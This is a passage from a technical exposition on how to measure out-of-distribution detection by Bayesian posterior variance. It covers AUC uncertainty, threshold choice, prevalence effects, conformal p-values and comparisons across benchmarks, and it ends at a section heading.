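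The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves it unchanged. The standard deviation therefore gives the same AUC as the variance, as does the logarithm of the variance if no variance is zero. For a classifier, this holds only if the square root is taken after averaging the variances over classes, because averaging the standard deviations instead can change the ranking. Suppose the standard deviations of three class probabilities are 0.20, 0.20 and 0 on one image and 0.22, 0.11 and 0.11 on another. The first image has the higher average variance (0.027 against 0.024), but the second has the higher average standard deviation (0.147 against 0.133).

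### How uncertain a measured AUC is

Nine inputs are far too few for a reliable AUC. Let $\theta$ be the AUC, $n_1$ the number of OOD inputs and $n_0$ the number of in-distribution inputs. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random OOD inputs both score above one random in-distribution input, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random OOD input scores above two random in-distribution inputs. These terms are needed because pairs that share an input aren't independent. The exact values depend on how the scores are distributed, but several quite different distributions gave nearly the same standard error, so they suggest using the values for exponential distributions:

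$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}$$

For $\theta = 0.80$ these are 0.667 and 0.711. With four OOD inputs and five in-distribution inputs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 3 \times 0.0267 + 4 \times 0.0711}{20}} \approx 0.16$$

With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the standard error of the AUC falls to about 0.01. Enlarging only one group helps much less. At the same AUC, 100 inputs of each kind give a standard error of 0.031, and adding 9,900 in-distribution inputs lowers it only to 0.027. OOD examples are often harder to collect, so their number usually limits the precision of the test.

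The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 0.48 to 1.12 for the nine inputs, but an AUC can't exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that the estimates are skewed towards 0.5, more so when the true AUC is close to 1, and they advise using an asymmetric interval in that case.

The bootstrap avoids both the formula and the symmetry. It has three steps:

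1. Draw five in-distribution scores at random from the original five, with replacement, and four OOD scores from the original four in the same way.
2. Compute the AUC of this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives an interval.

For these nine inputs, the bootstrap standard error is also about 0.16. The interval is only rough with so few inputs, because resampling can't produce any score that wasn't in the original test. If several inputs come from one source, such as frames from the same video, the resampling should draw whole videos, because a thousand frames from ten videos hold much less information than a thousand unrelated images.

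Comparing two detectors can take a lot of data. By Hanley and McNeil's calculation, detecting a true difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability takes 176 inputs of each kind per detector, if each detector gets its own inputs and the test is one-sided at the 5% level. Running both detectors on the same inputs takes fewer, since an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Hanley and McNeil's *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives the correction for this correlation. If both AUCs have a standard error of 0.01, their difference has a standard error of 0.014 when the errors are independent, but only 0.006 when their correlation is 0.8. A bootstrap gets the same benefit if it uses the same resampled inputs for both detectors.

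The standard error also shows why tuning on the test inputs is a problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, and each AUC estimate has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would exceed the true AUC by about 0.06 on average. Correlated errors make the excess smaller but don't remove it.

None of this accounts for the randomness of training. A second ensemble, trained from different random starts, would have a different AUC on the same inputs. Wang and colleagues repeat each experiment ten times for this reason, and Hofman and colleagues three times. Three runs can reveal a serious problem, but they are too few to measure the spread with any precision.

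### Fewer draws, lower AUC

The AUC measures the whole procedure, including the noise from estimating each variance with a limited number of draws. Suppose the true variance is the same on all in-distribution inputs and nine times higher on every OOD input. With unlimited draws, the AUC would be 1. With $M$ independent Gaussian draws, and independent errors for the two inputs in a pair, an OOD input outranks an in-distribution one when

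$$9 \times \frac{\chi^2_{\text{ood}}}{M-1} > \frac{\chi^2_{\text{id}}}{M-1}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ terms are independent chi-squared variables with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. With three draws, each of them has two degrees of freedom, which makes it an exponential variable. The chance is then simply $9/(9+1) = 0.90$. The table gives this and other cases, including a true variance only twice as high:

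| Draws | AUC, OOD variance 9 times higher | AUC, OOD variance 2 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Five draws are nearly enough for an easy problem. On a hard one, a low AUC could come from a poor posterior or from too few draws, and you can't tell which from the AUC alone. Wang and colleagues use five networks in a standard ensemble and ten draws for their Bayesian methods, so some of their variance scores might have done better with more. Plotting the AUC against the number of draws takes little compute and shows whether more draws would help. If the curve is still rising at the largest number available, the test understates what the posterior could do.

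### Equal areas, different detectors

A user eventually has to pick one threshold, and the AUC gives no hint of how the detector will perform there. Consider two more detectors, both with an AUC of 0.80:

- Detector A gives 80% of OOD inputs a higher variance than any in-distribution input, and the other 20% a lower variance than any in-distribution input.
- Detector B gives 20% of in-distribution inputs, perhaps badly written digits, a higher variance than any OOD input. All its other in-distribution inputs score below every OOD input.

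A user who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of in-distribution inputs would catch 80% of OOD inputs with detector A and none with detector B. A user who must catch every OOD input would have to flag all in-distribution inputs with A, but only 20% of them with B. The two ROC curves cross, and the area under each curve doesn't show which detector suits which user because it averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates.

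Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that the AUC doesn't measure how far apart the two groups' scores are. They simulated a detector with an AUC above 0.95 whose scores for the two groups were very close together. A threshold slightly too low would flag many in-distribution inputs, and one slightly too high would miss many OOD inputs.

They propose a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which rewards separation. It requires scores between 0 and 1. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, it averages two areas, one under the false-positive rate and the other under the share of OOD inputs missed. Lower is better. A little calculus shows that the AUTC depends only on the mean score in each group:

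$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \text{mean in-distribution score} - \text{mean OOD score}}{2}$$

For the nine inputs, the mean variances are 0.062 and 0.148, so the AUTC is about 0.46. Using standard deviations instead changes it to 0.43, although the detector could make the same decisions with either. They acknowledge that the measure is sensitive to such transformations. This seems a serious drawback for posterior variance, because there is no natural reason to prefer the variance, its square root or its logarithm. Plotting both error rates against the threshold, which they also recommend, gives the practical information without that problem.

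### When OOD inputs are rare

The true-positive rate is computed only from OOD inputs and the false-positive rate only from in-distribution inputs, so neither they nor the AUC depend on how common OOD inputs are. But a person who responds to alarms cares about precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are.

Take a detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs and falsely flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, and suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs,

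$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector flags 90% of them, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be correct. Even an AUC close to 1 doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate that low at 90% detection.

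Test sets often contain similar numbers of each kind of input, which makes precision look far better than it will be in use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of detecting AI agent failures, 87% of the test runs were failures and precision was close to 1. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 63%, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed, and 0.06 if 1% did. The ranking of two detectors can also change. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble has a precision of 0.13 when 1% of the images are AI-generated, compared with 0.57 for a single detector, because the ensemble produces about nine times as many false alarms.

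*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) checked the formula on real data. A detector's average precision was 0.955 on two collections in which most or all cases were positive. On a third, where 10.5% were positive, it was 0.183. The formula predicted 0.177, but that prediction used the third collection's own true-positive rate, which a user often won't know beforehand.

If the user can put a cost on each kind of mistake, the ROC curve and the share of OOD inputs together determine the best threshold. It minimises

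$$\pi\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,c_{\text{alarm}}$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector has the ROC curve from the nine inputs. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.04, which catches all the OOD inputs. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, the best threshold for the same detector, with the same AUC, is 0.30, which catches only a quarter of them.

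### The choice of OOD inputs

An AUC describes a detector together with one particular OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much this can matter with two existing detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set so that each falsely flags 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the detectors miss these shares of the OOD images:

| OOD dataset | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
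| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects) | 4% | 14% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 11% | 5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 51% | 5% |

ODIN scores images by a single network's highest class probability after some adjustments, and SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. ODIN does better when tested on Tiny ImageNet, but SNGP does much better on house numbers. The ranking of different measures of disagreement on the same draws can also depend on the test set. Wang and colleagues averaged results over six kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 and found that variance did slightly better than mutual information at detecting house numbers but worse at detecting clothing.

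It therefore makes sense to report the AUC for each OOD dataset separately, or at least to separate near-OOD from far-OOD, as Hofman and colleagues do. They use two datasets of each kind for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When all the datasets are pooled into one AUC, good results on a large, easy dataset can hide poor results on a small, hard one. If 90% of the pooled OOD inputs have an AUC of 0.99 and the other 10% have 0.60, the pooled AUC is still about 0.95.

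### Measures for particular uses

The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. Lower is better, and random scores give about 0.95. In the nine-input example, reaching 95% means catching all four OOD inputs, so the threshold is 0.04 and FPR95 is 0.40. A good AUC doesn't ensure a good FPR95. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), a paper on visual anomaly detection, lists false alarms at high detection rates among the ways a model can fail regardless of its AUC.

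Researchers use the name FPR95 for two measures. Some papers treat OOD inputs as the positive class and others treat in-distribution inputs as positive, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that don't say which. With in-distribution inputs as positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses this version. For the nine inputs, this version gives 0.75 instead of 0.40, because accepting all five in-distribution inputs also means accepting the OOD inputs at 0.04, 0.10 and 0.15. The AUC is the same under both conventions if the score is reversed along with the labels.

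Partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve over only the false-positive rates that a user could tolerate. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average detection rate over the range. Up to a false-positive rate of 0.2, this average is 0.25 for the nine inputs, 0.80 for detector A and 0 for detector B. Random scores would give 0.10. The choice of range can change which detector scores higher, so the tester should fix it in advance. A narrow range needs a lot of data because few in-distribution inputs affect the result. With 1,000 of them, only the ten highest-scoring affect the partial AUC up to a false-positive rate of 1%.

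The precision-recall area plots precision against recall, another name for the true-positive rate. One common way to calculate it goes down the list from the highest score and averages the precision at each OOD input. In the example, the OOD inputs are first, third, fourth and sixth on the list:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{6}\right) \approx 0.77$$

If each in-distribution input appeared ten times, the same calculation would give about 0.39, while the AUC would stay at 0.80. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

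*What Information Matters?* (2026), on OOD detection in graph data, recommends the precision-recall area when OOD inputs are rare, because the ROC AUC can then look too optimistic. This helps only if the test has about the same share of OOD inputs as the detector will meet in use. On a test with equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution inputs, the precision-recall area can be just as misleading. The tester can fix this by giving in-distribution inputs more weight in the calculation, without collecting more of them.

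### A threshold from in-distribution inputs alone

A user needs labelled examples of future OOD inputs to find the FPR95 threshold. In practice, users therefore usually set a threshold using held-out in-distribution inputs, called the calibration set, which lets them control the false-positive rate but not the detection rate.

The simplest rule is to set the threshold at a high quantile of the calibration scores, such as the 95th percentile for a 5% false-positive rate. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. The false-positive rate should then be measured on separate in-distribution inputs, because the threshold was chosen to give the target rate on the calibration set.

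Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a version with an exact guarantee. For a new input with score $s$ and a calibration set of $n$ inputs, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at or above } s}{n + 1}$$

The detector flags the input if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the target false-positive rate. This works because a new in-distribution input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ scores. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the detector flags any score above the 50th highest in the calibration set. If there are no ties, a new in-distribution input has exactly a 50 in 1,000 chance of scoring that high. This holds for any networks and any quality of posterior, so a worse score has the same false-positive rate but detects fewer OOD inputs.

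The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 5% needs at least 19 calibration inputs and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999. The five in-distribution inputs in the example are too few for a 5% target.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. With a particular set, the false-positive rate on future inputs follows a Beta distribution:

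$$\mathrm{FPR} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\; n + 1 - \ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 10%, there is about a 5% chance that the real rate exceeds 15%. With 1,600 inputs, a rate above 12% is very unlikely. Lower targets are harder to meet accurately. With 1,600 inputs and a target of 1%, there is still about a 3% chance that the real rate exceeds 1.5%. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ for $n$ calibration inputs and a target rate of $\alpha$.

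A user who wants more certainty that the false-positive rate will stay within its target can raise the threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target with a chosen probability. For 999 calibration inputs, a target of 5% and a probability of 95%, the detector should flag scores above the 39th highest calibration score instead of the 50th. This lowers the average false-positive rate to 3.9%, but the detector also catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

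Novello and colleagues apply a related correction to the whole ROC curve. On standard image benchmarks, it lowers the AUC by one or two percentage points and gives 99% confidence that the curve doesn't understate the false-positive rates. The correction adds a safety margin, but they point out that the corrected AUC isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The margin also doesn't account for chance in which OOD inputs were selected.

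P-values can also address the problem of rare OOD inputs when inputs arrive in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of alarms that are false at or below $q$, averaged over calibration sets, without any estimate of how common OOD inputs are. But if the scores of OOD and in-distribution inputs overlap much, the procedure will often flag nothing. For example, flagging 10 inputs in a batch of 1,000 with $q = 10\%$ requires each of their p-values to be 0.001 or lower. That takes at least 999 calibration inputs, and with exactly 999, each flagged input must outscore all of them.

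Sometimes the number of alarms that people can review limits how many inputs the detector can flag. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and a team can check 50, the detector can flag only 0.5% of them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing the threshold based on review capacity, rather than on precision measured on a test set with an unrealistic share of failures.

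All these thresholds are reliable only if the in-distribution inputs and the scoring procedure stay the same. If the scanner ages and the digits become fainter, the false-positive rate can rise even if the threshold doesn't change, so the user needs fresh calibration inputs from time to time. Changing the number of draws can also change the false-positive rate. Suppose every in-distribution input has the same true variance and the outputs are Gaussian. A threshold set with 100 draws for a 5% false-positive rate is about 1.24 times the true variance. If the user then switches to five draws to save time, the variance estimates become much noisier, and about 29% of in-distribution inputs will exceed the threshold.

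## What detection tests have measured

A variance-based detector can have a low AUC because the posterior is poorly approximated or because variance is a poor signal of OOD inputs. Tests on real data rarely distinguish between these causes. In August 2026, Wizgall and colleagues published tasks with simulated labels, which can distinguish between them because the ideal posteriors are known. One experiment used these tasks to test OOD detection on wine data.

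### White wine with simulated labels

The inputs are eleven chemical measurements, such as acidity, pH and sulphur dioxide, of 4,898 white wines. Each simulated task takes four steps:

1. Choose 2,668 of the white wines as training inputs.
2. Draw one function at random from a known prior. This is the true relationship between a wine's chemistry and its label.
3. Compute the function's value for each training wine and add Gaussian noise of known variance.
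4. Combine the same prior with the noisy labels to get the ideal posterior.

The tested models received only the training wines and their noisy labels. The experiment used three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, sums of decision trees and small Bayesian neural networks), with five tasks for each. For the Gaussian-process tasks, the ideal posterior variance has an exact formula, so Wizgall and colleagues could use it as a detection score alongside the models' estimates.

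Each model then scored 1,500 held-out white wines and 1,500 red wines by its epistemic uncertainty, expressed as a variance. For a deep ensemble, this is the variance of the members' predictions.

| Score | AUC, all wines | AUC, wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal posterior variance (Gaussian-process tasks only) | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Gaussian process fitted to the data | 0.979 | 0.566 |
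| Bayesian linear regression | 0.979 | 0.485 |
| Dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| SWAG | 0.910 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on labelled red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The Mahalanobis distance is a wine's distance from the average training wine in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between the measurements. It uses no labels and no posterior, but on the full sets its AUC is only 0.004 below that of the ideal variance. Most red wines are far from the white ones, so almost any score that increases with distance detects them.

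Bayesian linear regression shows how little a model needs to learn to do well on this test. With an intercept, a weak prior and constant noise, its posterior variance is approximately

$$v(x) \approx \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{d(x)^2}{n-1}\right)$$

where $d(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance and $n$ is the number of training inputs. Ranking wines by this variance is the same as ranking them by distance. The simulated functions are generally not straight lines, so the model is wrong about the labels, but it still has an AUC of 0.979.

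### Red wines no farther away than white ones

To remove the effect of distance, Wizgall and colleagues divided the pooled distances of all the test wines into 20 ranges and kept equal numbers of red and white wines in each. On average, 134 wines of each colour remained, fewer than one in ten. The remaining whites were the ones farthest from the average training wine, and the remaining reds were the ones closest to it.

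The remaining reds still have less total sulphur dioxide than white wine, by 1.8 training standard deviations. Their pH and acidity are both 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations higher, which is unusual because acid lowers pH. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours can use such differences, and its AUC is 0.954.

The ideal posterior variance has a ROC AUC of only 0.643. Its median is 1.36 times as high for the red wines as for the matched white wines, but the two groups overlap heavily. Approximation can't explain the low score, because the posterior is exact and the prior and noise are correct.

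The classifier has an unfair advantage because it was trained on red wines and a detector wasn't, but its results show that the measurements contain enough information to separate the colours, and that the ideal variance leaves most of it unused. One likely reason is that variance responds only to differences that matter for the label. If the function changes slowly with sulphur dioxide, a wine with unusually little of it can still have a predictable label. The matched whites are also unusual, with few close neighbours in the training data, so their variance should be fairly high.

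The ensemble's AUC of 0.666 is an average over all three kinds of prior, so it does not show that the ensemble beats the ideal posterior. On the Gaussian-process tasks alone, the ensemble's AUC is 0.645, almost the same as the ideal 0.643. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, 134 wines of each colour give a standard error of about 0.03 in a single task, so a gap of 0.002 is too small to show a difference.

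More surprisingly, the ensemble matched the ideal AUC even though its variance did not closely match the ideal variance. After allowing for distance, the rank correlation with the ideal variance was only 0.37 for the ensemble, compared with 0.84 for the fitted Gaussian process and 0.90 for a variational approximation to a Gaussian process. Those two models reproduced the differences in variance among white wines much better than the ensemble did, but they underestimated how much the variance rises on red wines. The variational model's median variance was 1.05 times as high on the matched reds as on the matched whites, while the ensemble's was 1.49 times as high.

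Good estimates of variance on familiar inputs don't guarantee good detection. Across 19 methods, those that tracked the ideal variance better tended to rank higher by AUC on the full sets, with a rank correlation of 0.84. After distance matching, the correlation was about zero. This result comes from one pair of datasets with few matched wines, and Wizgall and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a general law.

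### Whether better sampling improves detection

If approximation error were the main obstacle, long HMC runs should detect OOD inputs much better than methods that use less compute. In the best-known test of this, from 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used 720 HMC draws from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each image by softmax confidence, the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, rather than by variance, and treated low confidence as a sign that the image was OOD.

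| OOD images | HMC | Ensemble of 50 | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 other classes) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

The last two columns show specialised detectors that each need only one trained network. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance between the network's internal features instead of between raw inputs. Both did far better than HMC on house numbers, even though HMC requires an enormous amount of computation.

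HMC's AUC was higher than the ensemble's by 0.029 on house numbers but by only 0.004 on CIFAR-100. If the test used 10,000 images of each kind, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.003, so the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

Scoring the same draws by variance might have given a different result, though not necessarily a better one. For some ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, some HMC draws gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. The variance for such an image is close to its maximum, so a variance-based detector would probably raise a false alarm. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that their broad prior favours very confident networks, whose probabilities can still be reasonable when averaged.

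Sampling around each member of an ensemble is a less compute-intensive way to improve on it. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, using SWAG, last-layer Laplace and a more flexible version of Laplace. They trained each network 30 times, combined up to 20 of the trained copies into an ensemble, and divided 200 draws equally among the members. The data included photographs, film reviews and molecules.

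The extra draws generally raised the AUC, but with ten or more members the gain was very small and predictions on familiar data got worse. On molecules, even the gain from SWAG seems to have come from its first step, which averages the weights saved during training. An ensemble of these averaged networks, with no draws around them, had a higher AUC than the full SWAG ensemble. In describing the test, Jordahn and colleagues don't say which score they used to compute the AUC, so it's unclear whether the extra draws improve detection by variance in particular.

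Another approach is to change the family of distributions. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices with $r$ columns each, $W = AB^{\top}$, and puts independent Gaussians on the entries of $A$ and $B$. Many weights then depend on the same entries, so the weights are correlated even though the entries are independent. A layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs distributions for $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$.

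They compared this low-rank method with ordinary mean-field inference, SWAG and ensembles of five. The score was mutual information for the two classifiers and the standard deviation for the air-quality forecasts:

| Training data | OOD data | Low-rank | Mean-field | SWAG | Ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive-care patients | Newborn patients | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.634 | 0.738 |
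| Air quality in Beijing | Air quality in Guangzhou | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.585 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews | News articles | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.658 |

The air-quality row is the most direct evidence about variance, because it uses the standard deviation, which ranks inputs in the same order as the variance. Mean-field inference did no better than chance in that test, while the low-rank method scored close to the ensemble. This fits the earlier argument that ignoring correlations can remove the signal, but the mean-field and low-rank methods also train very different numbers of parameters.

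Toure and Stephens chose the low-rank method's ranks by comparing settings partly on their OOD AUC, so its reported figures are somewhat too high if they used the same OOD data in the final test. The results for patients also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.061 for the ensemble and 0.018 for the low-rank method. Toure and Stephens warn that a very low weight on the Kullback–Leibler penalty can make the distribution so narrow that the draws hardly disagree.

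Combining five separately trained low-rank models, with 20 draws from each, raised the AUC on the film reviews to 0.731. In the same comparison, the AUC was 0.638 on average for one low-rank model and 0.658 for five ordinary networks. The gain is much larger than Jordahn and colleagues found with big ensembles, but it comes from a single run.

The film-review classifier is a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and its ordinary version has 9.9 million weights. Researchers have also developed Bayesian versions of low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a large pre-trained model and trained while its original weights stay fixed. Toure and Stephens train the whole network from scratch, so their results are little evidence of whether sampled adapters would disagree on unfamiliar text. Those adapters could agree too much because they would all share the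 same pre-trained model.

### Standard deviation, mutual information and entropy

The film-review test also offers a direct comparison between two measures of disagreement. The models, draws and texts are the same, and only the score changes:

| Model | AUC, mutual information | AUC, standard deviation | Precision-recall area, mutual information | Precision-recall area, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
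| Ensemble of 5 | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Low-rank | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Mean-field | 0.622 | 0.623 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| One ordinary network | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The standard deviation's AUC is equal or slightly higher throughout, by at most 0.005. This small difference is unsurprising because, with two classes, the two scores are closely related and rank inputs differently mostly when the average predictions differ.

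Toure and Stephens describe the standard deviation as reflecting total uncertainty, but it appears to measure only the spread between draws. That spread is always zero for a single network, which would explain why the single network's AUC was exactly 0.5. A measure that included ambiguity in the prediction would vary between texts even with one network.

The precision-recall areas are high largely because most of the test texts are OOD. The test has 7,600 news articles, which are OOD, and only 872 film reviews, so 89.7% of the texts are OOD. A detector with no information (last row) therefore has a precision-recall area of 0.897, and the ensemble's 0.932 is a modest improvement.

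Treating the film reviews as the positive class lowers this baseline to 0.103. With the standard deviation as the score, the ensemble then has an area of 0.282 and the low-rank model 0.303, which reverses their order. The low-rank model is apparently better at giving some reviews lower scores than almost any news article, even though it ranks fewer pairs correctly overall.

The choice of score can matter much more than this. In their 2025 tests with small training sets, Raina and Schmah compared mutual information with the entropy of the averaged prediction and with scores based on average logits. They didn't test variance. These are average AUCs over four OOD datasets:

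| Model and score | Trained on 1,000 MNIST digits | Trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.733 | 0.905 |
| Bayesian network, mutual information | 0.904 | 0.687 |
| Bayesian network, entropy | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Bayesian network, highest average logit | 0.935 | 0.926 |

On digits, all three Bayesian scores clearly beat the ordinary network. The gap was even larger with only 500 training digits. For handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the ordinary network's entropy had an AUC of 0.145, which means the network was usually less uncertain about the unfamiliar characters than about the digits. Mutual information had an AUC of 0.939.

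Some of this advantage may come from the Bayesian network being a better classifier. After training on 500 images, it classified 92.6% of test digits correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network. With 5,000 training images, the accuracies were nearly equal (97.9% and 97.0%), and mutual information still had the higher AUC on all four OOD datasets, but by smaller margins.

On photographs, mutual information was the worst score in the table by a wide margin. Its AUC against pictures of textures was 0.56. The threshold that caught 95% of the textures flagged only 55% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the other 45% had less disagreement than nearly all the textures. That 45% contributes at least $0.45 \times 0.95 \approx 0.43$ to the AUC, which leaves at most about 0.14 from the flagged 55%. A texture therefore outscored a flagged photograph at most about a quarter of the time, so the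 flagged photographs usually caused more disagreement than the textures did.

Raina and Schmah think the prior is responsible. They used a mixture of two Gaussians for the digits but a single Gaussian per weight, based on a pre-trained network, for the photographs. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different networks and different kinds of image. Draws that stay close to one pre-trained solution may give similar predictions for a texture because they all respond to it in the same way.

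Entropy did well here even though it includes aleatoric uncertainty, which the earlier advice was to leave out of the score. One reason is that most photographs in CIFAR-10 have a clear label, so ambiguity causes fewer false alarms than in the wine study, and low confidence shared by all the draws can help identify an OOD image. In the wine study, label noise varied greatly from one white wine to another, and adding each model's estimate of that noise to the score made most neural-network detectors worse. For one version of the Laplace approximation, the AUC on the full sets fell from 0.950 to 0.619.

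### Results on ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are small, and the wine data have only eleven inputs. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published a larger comparison with their *probly* software, using a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They scored every image by epistemic uncertainty and averaged each method's AUC over three runs. The near-OOD average covers the SSB-hard and NINCO datasets, and the far-OOD average covers Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

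On the far-OOD images, deep ensembles and CreRL both clearly outperformed a single network. CreRL represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one distribution over models. Evidential methods, which train one network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty without any draws, were among the worst. In the wine study, an evidential network also did poorly, with an AUC of 0.48 on the full sets, compared with 0.98 for distance alone.

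Different methods can define epistemic uncertainty differently, so the ImageNet ranking compares whole methods. The ensemble's result is good evidence that disagreement between separately trained networks helps detect far-OOD photographs, but it doesn't show that variance is the best measure of that disagreement. The order of the wine detectors changed a lot after distance matching, so the far-OOD ranking may not hold for near-OOD images.

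The benefit also depended on the task. When Hofman and colleagues used total uncertainty to reject ImageNet photographs that a model was likely to misclassify, the single network was highly competitive.

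## When exact Bayesian inference still gives low variance on unfamiliar inputs

In the wine study, even the ideal posterior variance barely separated red wines from equally distant white ones, so poor approximations can't be the only reason variance-based detectors fail. D'Angelo and Henning argue that Bayesian inference and OOD detection have no intrinsic connection. They make their simplest argument with only two possible functions.

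### Two hypotheses

Suppose the prior allows only the functions $g$ and $h$, and after training $g$ has posterior probability $p$. The mean output at $x$ is $p\,g(x) + (1-p)\,h(x)$, and the posterior variance is

$$v(x) = p(1-p)\,\big(g(x) - h(x)\big)^2$$

The training data affect only $p$, which is the same for every input, so training can't change how the detector ranks inputs. If $g$ and $h$ differ by 1 at the training inputs and by 0.2 at an unfamiliar input, the variance at the training inputs is 25 times the variance at the unfamiliar one, regardless of where the training data lie or how many there are.

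In the version that D'Angelo and Henning use, $g$ and $h$ differ at every input and $g$ generates the data. The posterior soon concentrates on $g$, and the variance approaches zero everywhere. Suppose the two functions start out equally probable, the noise variance is 1, and the functions differ by 1 at each of 20 training inputs. A typical dataset then gives $h$ a posterior probability of about 0.00005. Even if $g$ and $h$ differ by 10 at an unfamiliar input, the variance there is only about 0.005. That is still 100 times the variance at the training inputs, but measuring it takes a very large number of draws. The chance that 100 draws are all $g$ is over 99%, and in that case every score is exactly zero and the AUC is 0.5.

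An obvious objection is that neural networks can represent far more than two functions. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, a shorter version of the argument, ask whether that flexibility is enough. For functions $f_i$ with posterior probabilities $p_i$, the variance is

$$v(x) = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,\big(f_i(x) - f_j(x)\big)^2$$

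Here the data can change the ranking, because they make some functions improbable and not others. But how much posterior samples disagree on unfamiliar inputs still depends on the prior over functions, which in a neural network comes from the architecture and the prior over the weights.

### Infinitely wide ReLU networks

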